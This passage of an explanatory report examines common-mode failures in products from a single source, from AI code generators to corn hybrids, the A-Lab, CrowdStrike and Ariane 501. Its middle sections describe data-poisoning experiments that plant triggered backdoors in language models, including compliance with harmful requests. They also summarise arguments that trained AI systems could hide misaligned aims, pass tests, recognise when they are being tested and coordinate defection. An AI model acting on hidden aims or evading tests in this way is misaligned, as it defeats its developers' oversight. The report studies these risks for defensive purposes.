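- A's source describes a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input.
- T, the computer and the program that compares the files contain no trigger that affects this test. T may be slow or have unrelated flaws.
- If the aim is to rule out malicious code, someone has also read A's source. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so an attack written openly in the source would pass.

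Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can fail together, but Wheeler argues that the circumstances of his method are different. Their students' programs had to agree on a million inputs, while here the only input that matters is the source of the compiler. T is also very unlikely to contain the same self-copying attack by accident, because such an attack takes clever programming. He concedes that their result applies if both compilers contain the same unintentional bug in translating the source. The method is therefore strong against a deliberate implant that T lacks, but weaker against an ordinary common-mode flaw.

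An attacker would have to corrupt T as well to escape detection. Defenders can make that harder by repeating the test with several different compilers, or by using one they have never published.

### Implanted triggers in language models

Language models can also contain implanted triggers, called backdoors. An attacker can create them through data poisoning, which means slipping chosen documents into the text that a model learns from. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

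Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments so far on poisoning a model's initial training, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to write normally otherwise.

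The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens (words or parts of words), about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

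The researchers also resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the data. Similar-looking phrases did not set off the switch, so a tester who tried something close to the trigger would probably still have missed the behavior.

In another experiment, poisoned examples in later training made a model comply with harmful requests, but only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests of ability as one trained without the poisoned examples, so a company that chose its generator by such tests would have no reason to reject it.

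These experiments used simple behaviours and do not show that an attacker could make a commercial model write flawed programs. In its own account of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to implant backdoors in code than to produce gibberish, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. However, Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that poisoned AI code generators in later training.

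It is also unclear how long an implant lasts. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, and the rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text. They did not test whether an implant from initial training survives the further training that turns a model into a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues call earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

If implants do survive, a poisoned page could affect more than one generator. Companies that collect text from the same websites might all train on the same 250 documents, and the experiments give no reason to expect the largest of their models to be safe. The study did not test models from several companies, but models from different companies already invent the same package names. If they also shared implants, switching to another company's model would offer less protection than it seems to.

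### Why two AI models allow no exact comparison

The company could send every request to a second model and compare the results, but two models without hidden defects would still write different payroll programs, so a difference in the code would be little evidence of a defect. Wheeler's test avoids this problem by comparing two files that should be identical because a precise source determines both, rather than directly comparing the outputs of two different compilers. A request in ordinary language does not determine a program so exactly.

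The company could use back-to-back testing to compare what the two programs do instead of how they are written, but this reveals a difference only on inputs that somebody tries. A formal proof can cover every input, as the Galápagos tool's proofs do for small functions, but this works only if the two programs are supposed to agree on all of them. Two payroll programs might round a fraction of a penny differently, and both could be right if the request doesn't mention rounding.

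Applying Wheeler's method to the model itself would be even harder. The counterpart of a compiler's source code would be the training data and the program that trains the model. To reproduce the model exactly, someone would have to repeat the entire training with every random choice the same. Even a perfect match would show only that the model came from that data, which would include the poisoned documents.

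Wheeler's method still relies on people to inspect the source, which is practical for a compiler but not for training data. The largest model in the poisoning experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,500 years to finish. Software can search the data much faster, but someone has to specify what it should look for.

An AI generator is in one respect easier to check than Thompson's compiler, which hid the defect in the executable, a file people rarely read. A model usually writes source code, so a reviewer can find a planted flaw by reading the program, without knowing what request triggered it. The reviewer may still miss the flaw if the generator writes too much code to read, or if they don't recognise the flaw when they see it.

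### Misaligned aims as a hidden defect

Someone deliberately planted each of the defects described so far. Some AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, worry that training could produce a similar defect without anyone planting it.

Developers train models by searching for behaviour that scores well and reinforcing it. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that a system seeking influence for its own purposes would also score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour would not remove such a system, and might even favour one that was better at appearing trustworthy. Christiano feared that society could come to depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover from what he called a "correlated automation failure".

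Christiano's argument contains two ways for systems to fail together, which need different assumptions. In one, systems with hidden aims behave well until they could stop cooperating and still keep the influence they have gained. The trigger is a state of the world that a trial cannot fully reproduce, and each system would have to recognise that state and tell it apart from a test. Christiano argues that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, so the systems would not need a common origin.

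Systems without hidden aims can also fail together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack can put some systems in conditions unlike those of their training, causing them to fail. Their failures make conditions worse for other systems, which then fail too. This resembles Hughes's model, in which components fail together because they share an environment, but here each failure also changes the environment. Two programs with unrelated flaws could therefore fail one after the other even if the first shock would have affected only one of them. Developers can test for part of this risk by simulating the loss of power or other services.

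Thompson's compiler and the poisoned models show that a system can pass ordinary tests and behave differently when a trigger appears, but not how often training would produce hidden aims that nobody planted. Christiano said he did not know how often this would happen, though he found it very plausible that it would happen by default. One reason for reassurance, he said, is that training changes a system gradually, so the system may start to pursue roughly the right goal before it is capable enough to gain anything by pretending.

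#### One model for everything

In a 2020 passage that *Homogeneity* reproduces, Evan Hubinger asked whether advanced AI systems will all be equally aligned or misaligned, or whether some will be aligned and others not. He expected them to be much alike, since developers would copy one system or the methods that produced it. The first such system would then matter a great deal, because the rest would probably share its soundness or its hidden defects.

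Suppose each generator has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden defect that affects everything it makes. If a company uses one generator to make 100 programs, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them are affected; otherwise none are. If it divides the work equally among ten generators whose defects are independent, the chance that all 100 programs are affected falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that at least ten are affected rises to 65 percent. A single generator is the better choice if ten affected programs would be as disastrous as 100. It also lets the company concentrate its checks on one generator.

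This reasoning assumes that systems with a common origin stay alike. Developers often train copies of the same model further for different jobs, and Hubinger expected this to direct the model to a task without changing its underlying aims. The poisoning experiments give some reason to doubt this, because a few examples in later training added a trigger that the original model lacked, and clean training weakened a different trigger. However, these were simple behaviours, and a general aim might be harder to change.

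Hubinger also thought that similar systems with hidden aims could more easily wait and act together, which would give people less warning. To do so, they would have to be good at hiding those aims before they could do serious harm. If even one revealed its aims early, developers would have reason to suspect the rest, because they share an origin.

#### Different systems as checks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He later recommended "open agencies", in which several AI systems take different roles in a task and people guide the work. One system might propose a plan while others look for faults in it. He argues that with enough variety and careful design, developers can make such systems very unlikely to collude against their users.

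Drexler notes that language models can readily play diverse roles, so the same model could write, test and review a program. If the model had an implanted trigger and the request contained it, all three roles might be affected at once. Using three different models would help only if they had not learned the same trigger. Wheeler's method places the same condition on the second compiler.

Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that the benefit of combining several AI safety techniques depends on how correlated their failures are.

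## Cases in which many products failed from one source

Experiments can show that separately made products share a flaw, but not how much damage the flaw does once the products are in use. Three real cases give some idea: a disease that struck many varieties of corn, a set of predicted crystals that a robotic laboratory reported making, and a faulty update to a security program. In each case, the products had passed trials before anyone recognised the flaw they shared.

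### The corn blight of 1970

Most American corn farmers plant hybrid seed, which seed companies make by crossing two parent lines. A corn plant has both male and female flowers, so the company must stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which contain the male flowers. Breeders later found a cheaper method that used "Texas" cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it from its mother. Plants with the Texas type produce no working pollen, so nobody has to remove their tassels.

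Breeders could combine this cytoplasm with many different sets of nuclear genes. Two hybrids could therefore differ in height, yield and ripening time, and perform differently in separate field trials, but still have the same cytoplasm. Until 1970, nearly all the male-sterile corn that companies used to make seed had the Texas type, according to *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, a North Dakota State University teaching page. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) notes that most of the hybrid seed farmers planted in 1970 came from such plants.

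The Texas cytoplasm also made plants highly vulnerable to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Bruns (2017) explains in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* that the older race had seldom mattered economically, but the new one damaged stalks and ears as well as leaves. Bruns estimates that the epidemic destroyed 15 percent of the crop and cost $1.0 billion, or at least $6 billion in 2015 prices. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* gives similar figures, about 16 percent and $8 billion in current terms.

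Even ten years of field trials in the United States could not reveal this weakness while the new race was absent. Bruns dates its arrival in the Corn Belt, the main growing region, to 1969. Doyle (1985), in *Altered Harvest*, traces the first signs to the summer of 1968, when ears rotted on a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa and scientists mistook the rot for a combination of two familiar diseases.

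A much earlier warning came from the Philippines, where researchers found the new race in 1961, eight years before the date Bruns gives for its arrival in the Corn Belt. Because the weakness was in the cytoplasm, damage to one hybrid was evidence that every other hybrid with the same cytoplasm was vulnerable, however well the others had done in their own trials.

*Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (National Research Council, 1972), as quoted by Doyle, blamed "a quirk in the technology". It also observed, in a passage quoted in The Sun Magazine's *Tarnished Gold*, that hybrid corn had already lost much of its diversity by 1960 and that all the serious widespread corn epidemics had come since. This timing suggests that the loss of diversity contributed to the epidemics, but farming changed in other ways over the same period.

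According to a later report from the National Academies, the 1972 study was meant to warn that other major crops could suffer similar outbreaks. In cotton, for example, six varieties covered 68 percent of the area planted in the United States in 1970. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* repeats this figure, which came from an Academy committee.

Most of the country's corn had the vulnerable cytoplasm, but the epidemic destroyed only about a sixth of the crop, so a flaw can be widely shared without making every product fail.

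The epidemic lasted only one year, partly because companies were able to go back to making seed by removing tassels by hand. NDSU notes that the resulting hybrids did not perform as well as the Texas ones, but they resisted the disease and saved the country from losing its entire hybrid harvest the following year.

### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that tries to make materials that calculations predict to be stable. The researchers chose targets from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals, and cross-checked them against predictions from Google DeepMind. AI models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots then mixed and heated the powders,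 and other AI models identified the products. The paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

The dispute over this result concerns where the atoms sit. A crystal is a repeating pattern of sites, and in an ordered crystal each site belongs to one element. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share a set of sites at random. The calculations behind the database cannot treat a site as half magnesium and half nickel, so the database lists an ordered version of every compound, including compounds whose atoms mix in reality.

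The A-Lab's designs and the test of its products both came from a source that left out disorder. The lab identified each product by measuring how it scattered X-rays and comparing the peaks with those expected from the target. It had no experimental reports on its targets, so it simulated their peaks from the ordered structures in the database. Order often adds only a few small peaks, so a disordered product can look much like an ordered target.

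Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the results. The original paper classed 36 products as full successes, including two that needed human help, and another seven as partial successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36.

| Error | Full successes affected, out of 36 |
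|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| Very poor match between the proposed structure and the X-ray data | 18 |
| Data matched to a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

They concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. Two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

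In some cases the error could have been detected from the data. The ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, should produce a peak at about 21 degrees, but the A-Lab's data had none there. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also matched a random mixture. Interpolating between pure magnesium oxide and pure nickel oxide gives 4.2035 ångströms for a three-to-one mixture, and the A-Lab's figure was 4.2031.

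In other cases the X-ray test could not have settled whether the metals in a product were ordered. The ordered form of a magnesium–vanadium–copper oxide would have an extra peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10. Five other products contained lead, antimony and a third metal. In three of them, the third metal scatters X-rays so much like antimony that the test could hardly detect whether the two were ordered. Disordered versions of all five had been in the scientific literature since the 1980s.

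Susan Latturner, a chemist who was not involved in either paper, told Chemistry World (2024) that many of the A-Lab's products had identical X-ray patterns. The lab had made several variants of one compound by substituting elements, and its AI had treated each change in composition as a new compound.

#### The authors' reply and correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

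In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* saying that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They judged the platform right about 36 and the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this re-analysis. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, and these 36 are not the same set that Leeman and colleagues counted.

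Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so making a compound that chemists have known for decades can be a successful synthesis without being a discovery. The two groups also disagree about what some of the samples contained. Leeman and colleagues think several were mixtures of other known substances, while Szymanski and colleagues say the data in each of the 36 cases fit satisfactorily only if the target is present.

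The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that the lab ran a synthesis campaign automatically, but limits its claims about success and novelty to those in the correction. Another review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, repeats the original claim of 41 new compounds.

#### How far the error extends

Disorder has also misled researchers who used a different generator. To test MatterGen, a Microsoft AI model that proposes crystals directly, its developers made one of its proposals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) reports a later analysis, which argued that the product belonged to a known family of disordered compounds. Chemists had first made it in the early 1970s.

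Nobody knows exactly how many other predictions have this problem. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) compares predicted crystals with records of known disordered ones. In a sample of 50,000 stable predictions from GNoME, Google DeepMind's database, only 0.73 percent had a recorded disordered parent, a known compound with the same basic structure but with different elements sharing sites. The paper treats this as a lower bound, because the method misses any parent that isn't in the records. Manual inspection found plausible parents for many more, and other studies suggest that most GNoME structures are prone to disorder.

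Making the predicted compounds is a more direct test. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable.

| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted structure formed | 6 |
| The compound formed with a different, less stable structure | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure formed | 10 |
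| Another disordered mixture formed | 1 |
| Several other substances formed | 11 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

Disorder therefore accounts for at least 11 of the 28 compounds that did not form as predicted. About as many separated into other substances. Three of the six compounds that formed as predicted were new.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also used a model that estimates, from a compound's chemical formula alone, how likely the compound is to be disordered, meaning that its elements share sites. It gave the three new compounds a probability of 18 to 20 percent, and gave 90 percent to a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium that turned out to be disordered. A check for the shared flaw can thus take little effort, although it does not detect other problems. The model gave one compound of gadolinium, iron and germanium a 1 percent chance of disorder, but the predicted structure still failed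 to form.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that obtained 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family, and another that obtained none of 15 in a different family.

The A-Lab case shows that a common-mode flaw can affect designs other than software, and that an automated test can have the same flaw. It is weaker evidence about AI generators, because the ordered structures came from conventional physics calculations, while AI proposed the recipes and analysed the products. MatterGen generated its own proposal, but that case concerns a single compound. Both cases led to mistaken claims and wasted laboratory time, with no reported harm to anyone who used the materials.

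### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a crash there can stop the whole machine. Between full releases, the company sends small files of detection rules.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule introduced in February 2024. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. If a field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, the program did not read the corresponding value. Every rule of this type had a wildcard in the last field until 19 July, when a new rule required a specific value there. The program tried to read a twenty-first value, reached memory beyond the end of its data, and crashed Windows.

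The CrowdStrike update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number at over 8.5 million.

The program and its rules had been through several checks.

| Check | Why it missed the flaw |
|---|---|
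| Twelve automated test cases | All had a wildcard in the last field |
| Stress test of the new rule type | The test rule accepted any value |
| Several earlier rules in real use | All had a wildcard in the last field |
| Automatic validation of each new rule | The validator assumed that the program supplied 21 values |
| Microsoft's certification of Falcon releases | It used the rule files available at the time |

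The twelve test cases may have differed in other ways, but they all tested the last field in the same way. The earlier rules repeated that test on customers' computers, so months of operation without a crash provided no evidence about what would happen when a rule needed the missing value. The validator failed for a different reason, which was that it was built on the same wrong assumption as the rule it was checking.

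CrowdStrike has since added tests that put a specific value in each field in turn. It also checked its other types of rule for the same mismatch and found none.

The other major change was that CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages and gives customers some control over when and where they receive them. If the July file had gone to 1 percent of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company would have learned about the problem quickly, because a machine crashed the next time Windows sent the program a particular kind of routine notification. Staged release works especially well against this kind of flaw, but it would not reveal one like the clock-change error before the date that triggers it.

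Recovery took days. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the Windows machines that normally ran Falcon were back online.

The outage involved copies of one program. So did the failure of the Ariane 501 rocket, whose main and backup guidance units ran the same software. Neither case is evidence of how often different programs share a defect.

### The monoculture debate

In 2003, long before the outage, Dan Geer and six other security specialists warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had turned the world's computers into a monoculture. A weakness in one Windows machine was likely to exist in most others, so a single attack could spread almost everywhere. Geer and his colleagues wanted governments to depend less on one operating system.

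Ken Birman and Fred Schneider replied in 2009, in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, that the danger depends on the type of attack. Uniformity helps against attacks that exploit badly chosen settings, because staff who manage only one system can learn to set it up properly and apply the same settings everywhere. Uniformity is dangerous when attacks exploit mistakes in the software, but computers can automatically vary each copy of a program, for example by loading parts of it at random places in memory, so that an attack built for one copy fails on another. A third type of attack abuses the trust that one system places in another, and can happen whether or not the systems are alike. Birman and Schneider concluded that a monoculture with automatic variation is a sensible defence.

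Their point about settings applies to the exposed databases in Lovable's applications, where one safe default would have protected many customers at once. Automatic variation is less promising against the flaws that AI generators repeat, because moving a program in memory does not change how it calculates a night shift or which circle it draws around three points. It would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage either, since every copy would still have been missing the same value.

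Diversity also has a drawback that readers of Geer's argument can easily overlook. Suppose ten million computers run one security program with a 2 percent chance each year of a disastrous update. If the owners instead split the computers equally between two unrelated programs, each supplier would have less money for testing, and each program's risk might rise to, say, 3 percent.

| | One program | Two programs |
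|---|---|---|
| Average number of computers lost per year | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance of losing all ten million in a year | 2% | 0.09% |
| Chance of losing at least five million in a year | 2% | 5.9% |

The better choice depends on how large a loss must be to count as a disaster, as it does when dividing work among several AI generators. Here, though, the single program also has the lower average loss. The comparison would change if the two programs were as reliable as the single one, or if both suppliers had used the same AI model to write their code.

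### The closest comparison

The corn blight case most resembles that of a company with 100 programs from one AI generator. The hybrids were different products with different strengths, and breeders could judge each one separately. Their shared weakness came from the way companies made the seed, and American trials before the late 1960s did not include its trigger. The A-Lab is the better comparison when an AI model also writes the tests or reviews the results. CrowdStrike's customers had copies of one program, so that case is mainly useful for its lessons about repeated tests and staged release.

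The corn resembles the 100 programs only in part. Seed companies had chosen the Texas cytoplasm and could find out which hybrids had it. A generator's recurring flaw may be unknown until something fails, and it may affect only some of the artifacts, as the weakness in Lovable's applications did. The fungus also spread from plant to plant, whereas programs that mishandle the clock change do not infect one another. However, an attacker who knows of a shared weakness can reach many programs much faster than a fungus can spread across a continent.

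The cases also differ in how the flaw can be repaired. Seed companies could replace the vulnerable corn with seed made by an older method, and CrowdStrike could send one correction to every customer. The company with 100 programs would have to find out which ones measure time wrongly and correct each in its own code. If it used the same generator to make the corrections, it would also need to check that the generator had not repeated the mistake.

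## How nuclear, aviation and insurance practice allows for common causes

Engineers who design protection systems for reactors, chemical plants and aircraft usually install two, three or four of each critical part. They have long assumed that one cause can disable all of them, and have developed ways to allow for it. These methods are mostly for parts that back each other up, so a company whose 100 programs do different jobs would need to adapt them somewhat.

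### The beta factor

The simplest allowance is the *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a part's failures that strike all the redundant parts at once. If a part fails with probability *p* when needed, common causes account for β*p* and separate causes for (1 − β)*p*. A redundant pair fails if a common cause strikes or if both parts happen to fail separately, so the probability that the pair fails is about

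β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 5 percent, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 0.000051. Assuming independence would give 0.000001, which is about fifty times too low.

| Identical parts, any one of which is enough | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.000051 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.000050 |
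| 4 | 0.000000000001 | 0.000050 |

A second identical part makes total failure about twenty times less likely, but a third and fourth add almost no protection. A backup that shares no causes of failure with the first part would do as well as the second identical part even if it failed one time in twenty, since 0.001 × 0.05 is also 0.00005. A backup of different origin can therefore be worth as much as an identical one even if it is much less reliable.

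IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method for estimating β. Engineers complete a checklist on how well they have protected the redundant channels against common causes, then convert the score into β. *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria* gives one such checklist. Its items include whether the signal cables are separated at all positions, whether the channels are in separate racks or rooms, and whether separate people developed them from separate requirements without communicating. The IEC method also takes account of automatic diagnostic tests, because an alarm when one channel fails may give operators time to act before the other fails. The resulting estimate of β is an informed judgement, and it will be too low if the checklist omits an important dependency.

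In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish root causes from coupling factors. A root cause explains why a part fails, and a coupling factor explains why several parts fail for the same reason. In the company's case, the root cause is the mistaken way of measuring elapsed time, and the coupling factor is the generator that wrote it into every program. The company could correct the mistake or use different generators, but only correcting the mistake would make an individual program more reliable.

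The beta-factor model assumes every common cause makes all the parts fail, which is often too simple for a large group. Rausand and Lundteigen also cover the binomial failure rate model, in which a shared shock makes each part fail with some probability. The same β can fit either pattern. Suppose each of 100 artifacts fails from common causes with probability 0.00005. If those causes always disable all 100, the chance of losing them all is 0.00005. If each shock has a 50% chance of disabling each artifact, shocks must be twice as frequent to give the same failure probability, and each typically disables about 50.

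### Why hardware values do not suit software

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes the standard's method as one for "hardware-related" common-cause failures. Hardware can wear out, and regular tests limit how long a worn part stays in service unnoticed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a workshop for engineers, covers the effect of common causes and imperfect testing on such calculations. If hidden failures arise at a rate λ and engineers test the parts every *T* hours, a simplified formula for the average probability that a pair fails when needed is

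[(1 − β)λ*T*]²/3 + βλ*T*/2

Testing twice as often halves the common-cause term, because a hidden failure then lasts half as long on average. This does not work for a mistake in a program, because the mistake is there from the first day. The company would learn nothing new about the clock change by running the same tests every month.

Two copies of a program also share all of its mistakes, so β, the fraction of failures that affect both copies, is 100 percent for those mistakes when both receive the same input. Suppose each channel of a protection system has a hardware failure probability of 0.001, with β = 5 percent, and runs the same program, which gives a wrong answer one time in 10,000. Both channels then fail with probability 0.000051 from hardware and 0.0001 from software, or about 0.00015 in total. Applying the hardware β to all failures would give 0.000056, little more than a third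 of that. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp also consider software-based components particularly susceptible to common-mode failure (*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, 2023).

For separately written programs, the corresponding figure lies between the extremes. In the interceptor experiment with AI agents, when one randomly chosen program failed, a second failed on the same input about 15 percent of the time (calculated from the published totals). That figure comes from one task and one set of programs, so it would be unsafe to use it as β for anything else.

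### Digital controls in American reactors

For digital controls, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licence applicants assume that a shared design defect has caused a failure and work out whether the plant stays safe. It does not rely on a single number like β, because its staff hold that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such a failure is, but that engineers can analyse its effects.

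Concern about common-mode failures is older than digital technology. In 1969 the NRC's predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. The Commission approved its current policy in May 2023, and the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how reviewers should apply that policy. Applicants do not have to follow this guidance, but they must explain any differences from it and show that their alternative complies with the regulations.

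The policy requires every applicant to assess whether the plant has enough layers of defence, and enough diversity among them, to cope with common-cause failures in the proposed system. The assessment should be as thorough as the risk warrants. Reviewers expect more rigour for the system that shuts down the reactor than for a chiller that cools the control room, because staff have other ways to deal with a warm room. For a system with little importance to safety, analysing what would happen if it failed may be enough.

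An applicant can deal with a possible common-cause failure in several ways, alone or in combination.

| Approach | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Diversity within the system | Each diverse portion can perform the safety function by itself, and the portions share no resource or engineering tool whose failure could defeat them all |
| Testing | The tests covered every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes |
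| Another design technique | Which causes it deals with, how it does so and why it is effective |
| A diverse backup | The backup is good enough for the job and unlikely to suffer the same failure |
| Accepting the consequences | The plant would stay within its approved safety limits |
| Risk assessment | The failure adds little to the plant's risk, or the precautions are in proportion to it |

If the failure is a significant risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate, the policy requires a diverse backup. The backup may do a different job from the system it backs up, and an operator may start it by hand if time allows. It does not have to meet the full standard for safety equipment. The control room must also have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, such as removing heat from the core, and these must be unlikely to fail from the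 same cause. An applicant may propose a different arrangement if the plant is comparably safe.

These rules are more flexible than they were. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the Commission, on behalf of NRC staff, to accept risk-based arguments even for designs without any diverse automatic backup. The Commission agreed, with some changes. More revisions may follow, since the NRC released a draft of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* in March 2026. In July it proposed a wider licensing overhaul that, according to POWER magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, includes risk-informed alternatives to long-standing requirements.

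The testing requirement is far stricter than any of the company's trials. A program with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, which would take about 585,000 years to test at a million a second. The part of the payroll program that calculates the length of a shift has only about 757 million possible inputs in a year, if shifts last up to 24 hours and can start and end at any minute. At the same speed, a computer could test them all in 13 minutes, including those on the October night, but the company would still need an independent source of right answers.

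NRC reviewers also consider whether a shared defect could make equipment act when it should not. If an emergency cooling system starts only partly but indicates a full start, operators may take longer to understand the problem than if it had not started. Similarly, a payroll program's error is harder to notice when it pays a plausible but wrong amount than when it stops.

The NRC guidance mentions a published method for scoring a system's diversity, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it should not be the only justification for a design. A score based on the number of AI models a company uses would be equally hard to defend.

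### Ariane 501

Ariane 501, the first Ariane 5 rocket to fly, had two guidance units so that one could take over if the other failed. During its flight on 4 June 1996, both units shut down within about 0.05 seconds of each other, and the rocket broke up soon afterwards. An alarm after the first shutdown would not have helped, because the second followed so quickly.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had kept from Ariane 4. It helped align the guidance unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it had no use on Ariane 5. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a format that could hold only smaller numbers. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the conversion failed.

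Engineers had found seven variables at risk of this error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values could not become too large or had a wide safety margin, but they were wrong about the variable that caused the accident.

Their specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind, which makes sense when a random fault has damaged one unit and the other is healthy. Here both units were healthy and ran the same software under the same conditions, so the same error stopped both, the backup first. When the active unit stopped, it sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight information and turned the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

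The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board criticised a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" throughout the rocket's development. Engineers had treated software as correct until somebody showed it to be faulty, and the board recommended the opposite assumption.

The guidance unit had passed rigorous environmental tests, some beyond what Ariane 5 required. But nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the units with software models. The board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem. It recommended that test requirements include trajectory data, that outsiders review specifications and code, and that sensors keep providing their best estimates instead of stopping.

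A second unit with separately written software might have survived, but the missing trajectory could have misled its authors too.

### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus and Boeing drew different conclusions about separate software teams. Both make aircraft with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces.

Airbus uses two dissimilar types of flight-control computer, with different software. Traverse (2003), in slides on Airbus's flight controls, lists this dissimilarity alongside development to level A, the most demanding level in aviation's software standard. Airbus therefore used diversity in addition to careful development, whereas some early advocates of N-version programming had hoped diversity would let them accept less reliable programs. If a mistake survives careful development in one type of computer, the other may not contain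 it.

How much diversity an aircraft needs depends on what happens when its computers stop. The Airbus A310 used digital electronics for its slats, flaps and spoilers. Uncontrolled movement of these surfaces could be catastrophic, but losing the use of them only gave the crew more work, so the system could safely stop if something was wrong. The A320 and later models depend on computers for much more of their control, so stopping all the computers would not be safe.

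Airbus applied the same reasoning to power in the A380, adding electrically powered actuators (devices that move the control surfaces) to the hydraulic ones. Traverse lists dissimilarity as one advantage of the electrical actuators but warns that they bring new ways to fail. The arithmetic for redundant parts does not account for these new failures.

Boeing at first tried using three isolated teams to develop software for its 777 but later abandoned the idea. Y. C. Yeh explained the decision in a paper on the aircraft's flight computers. Experiments had shown that separately developed programs can contain similar errors. Boeing had also found that the basic requirements were the most common source of mistakes, either because they were wrong or because programmers misread them. Close communication between the people who write the requirements and those who write the software can prevent misreadings,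 but the rules that keep teams isolated restrict it. The decision did not rule out diversity in hardware or other tools.

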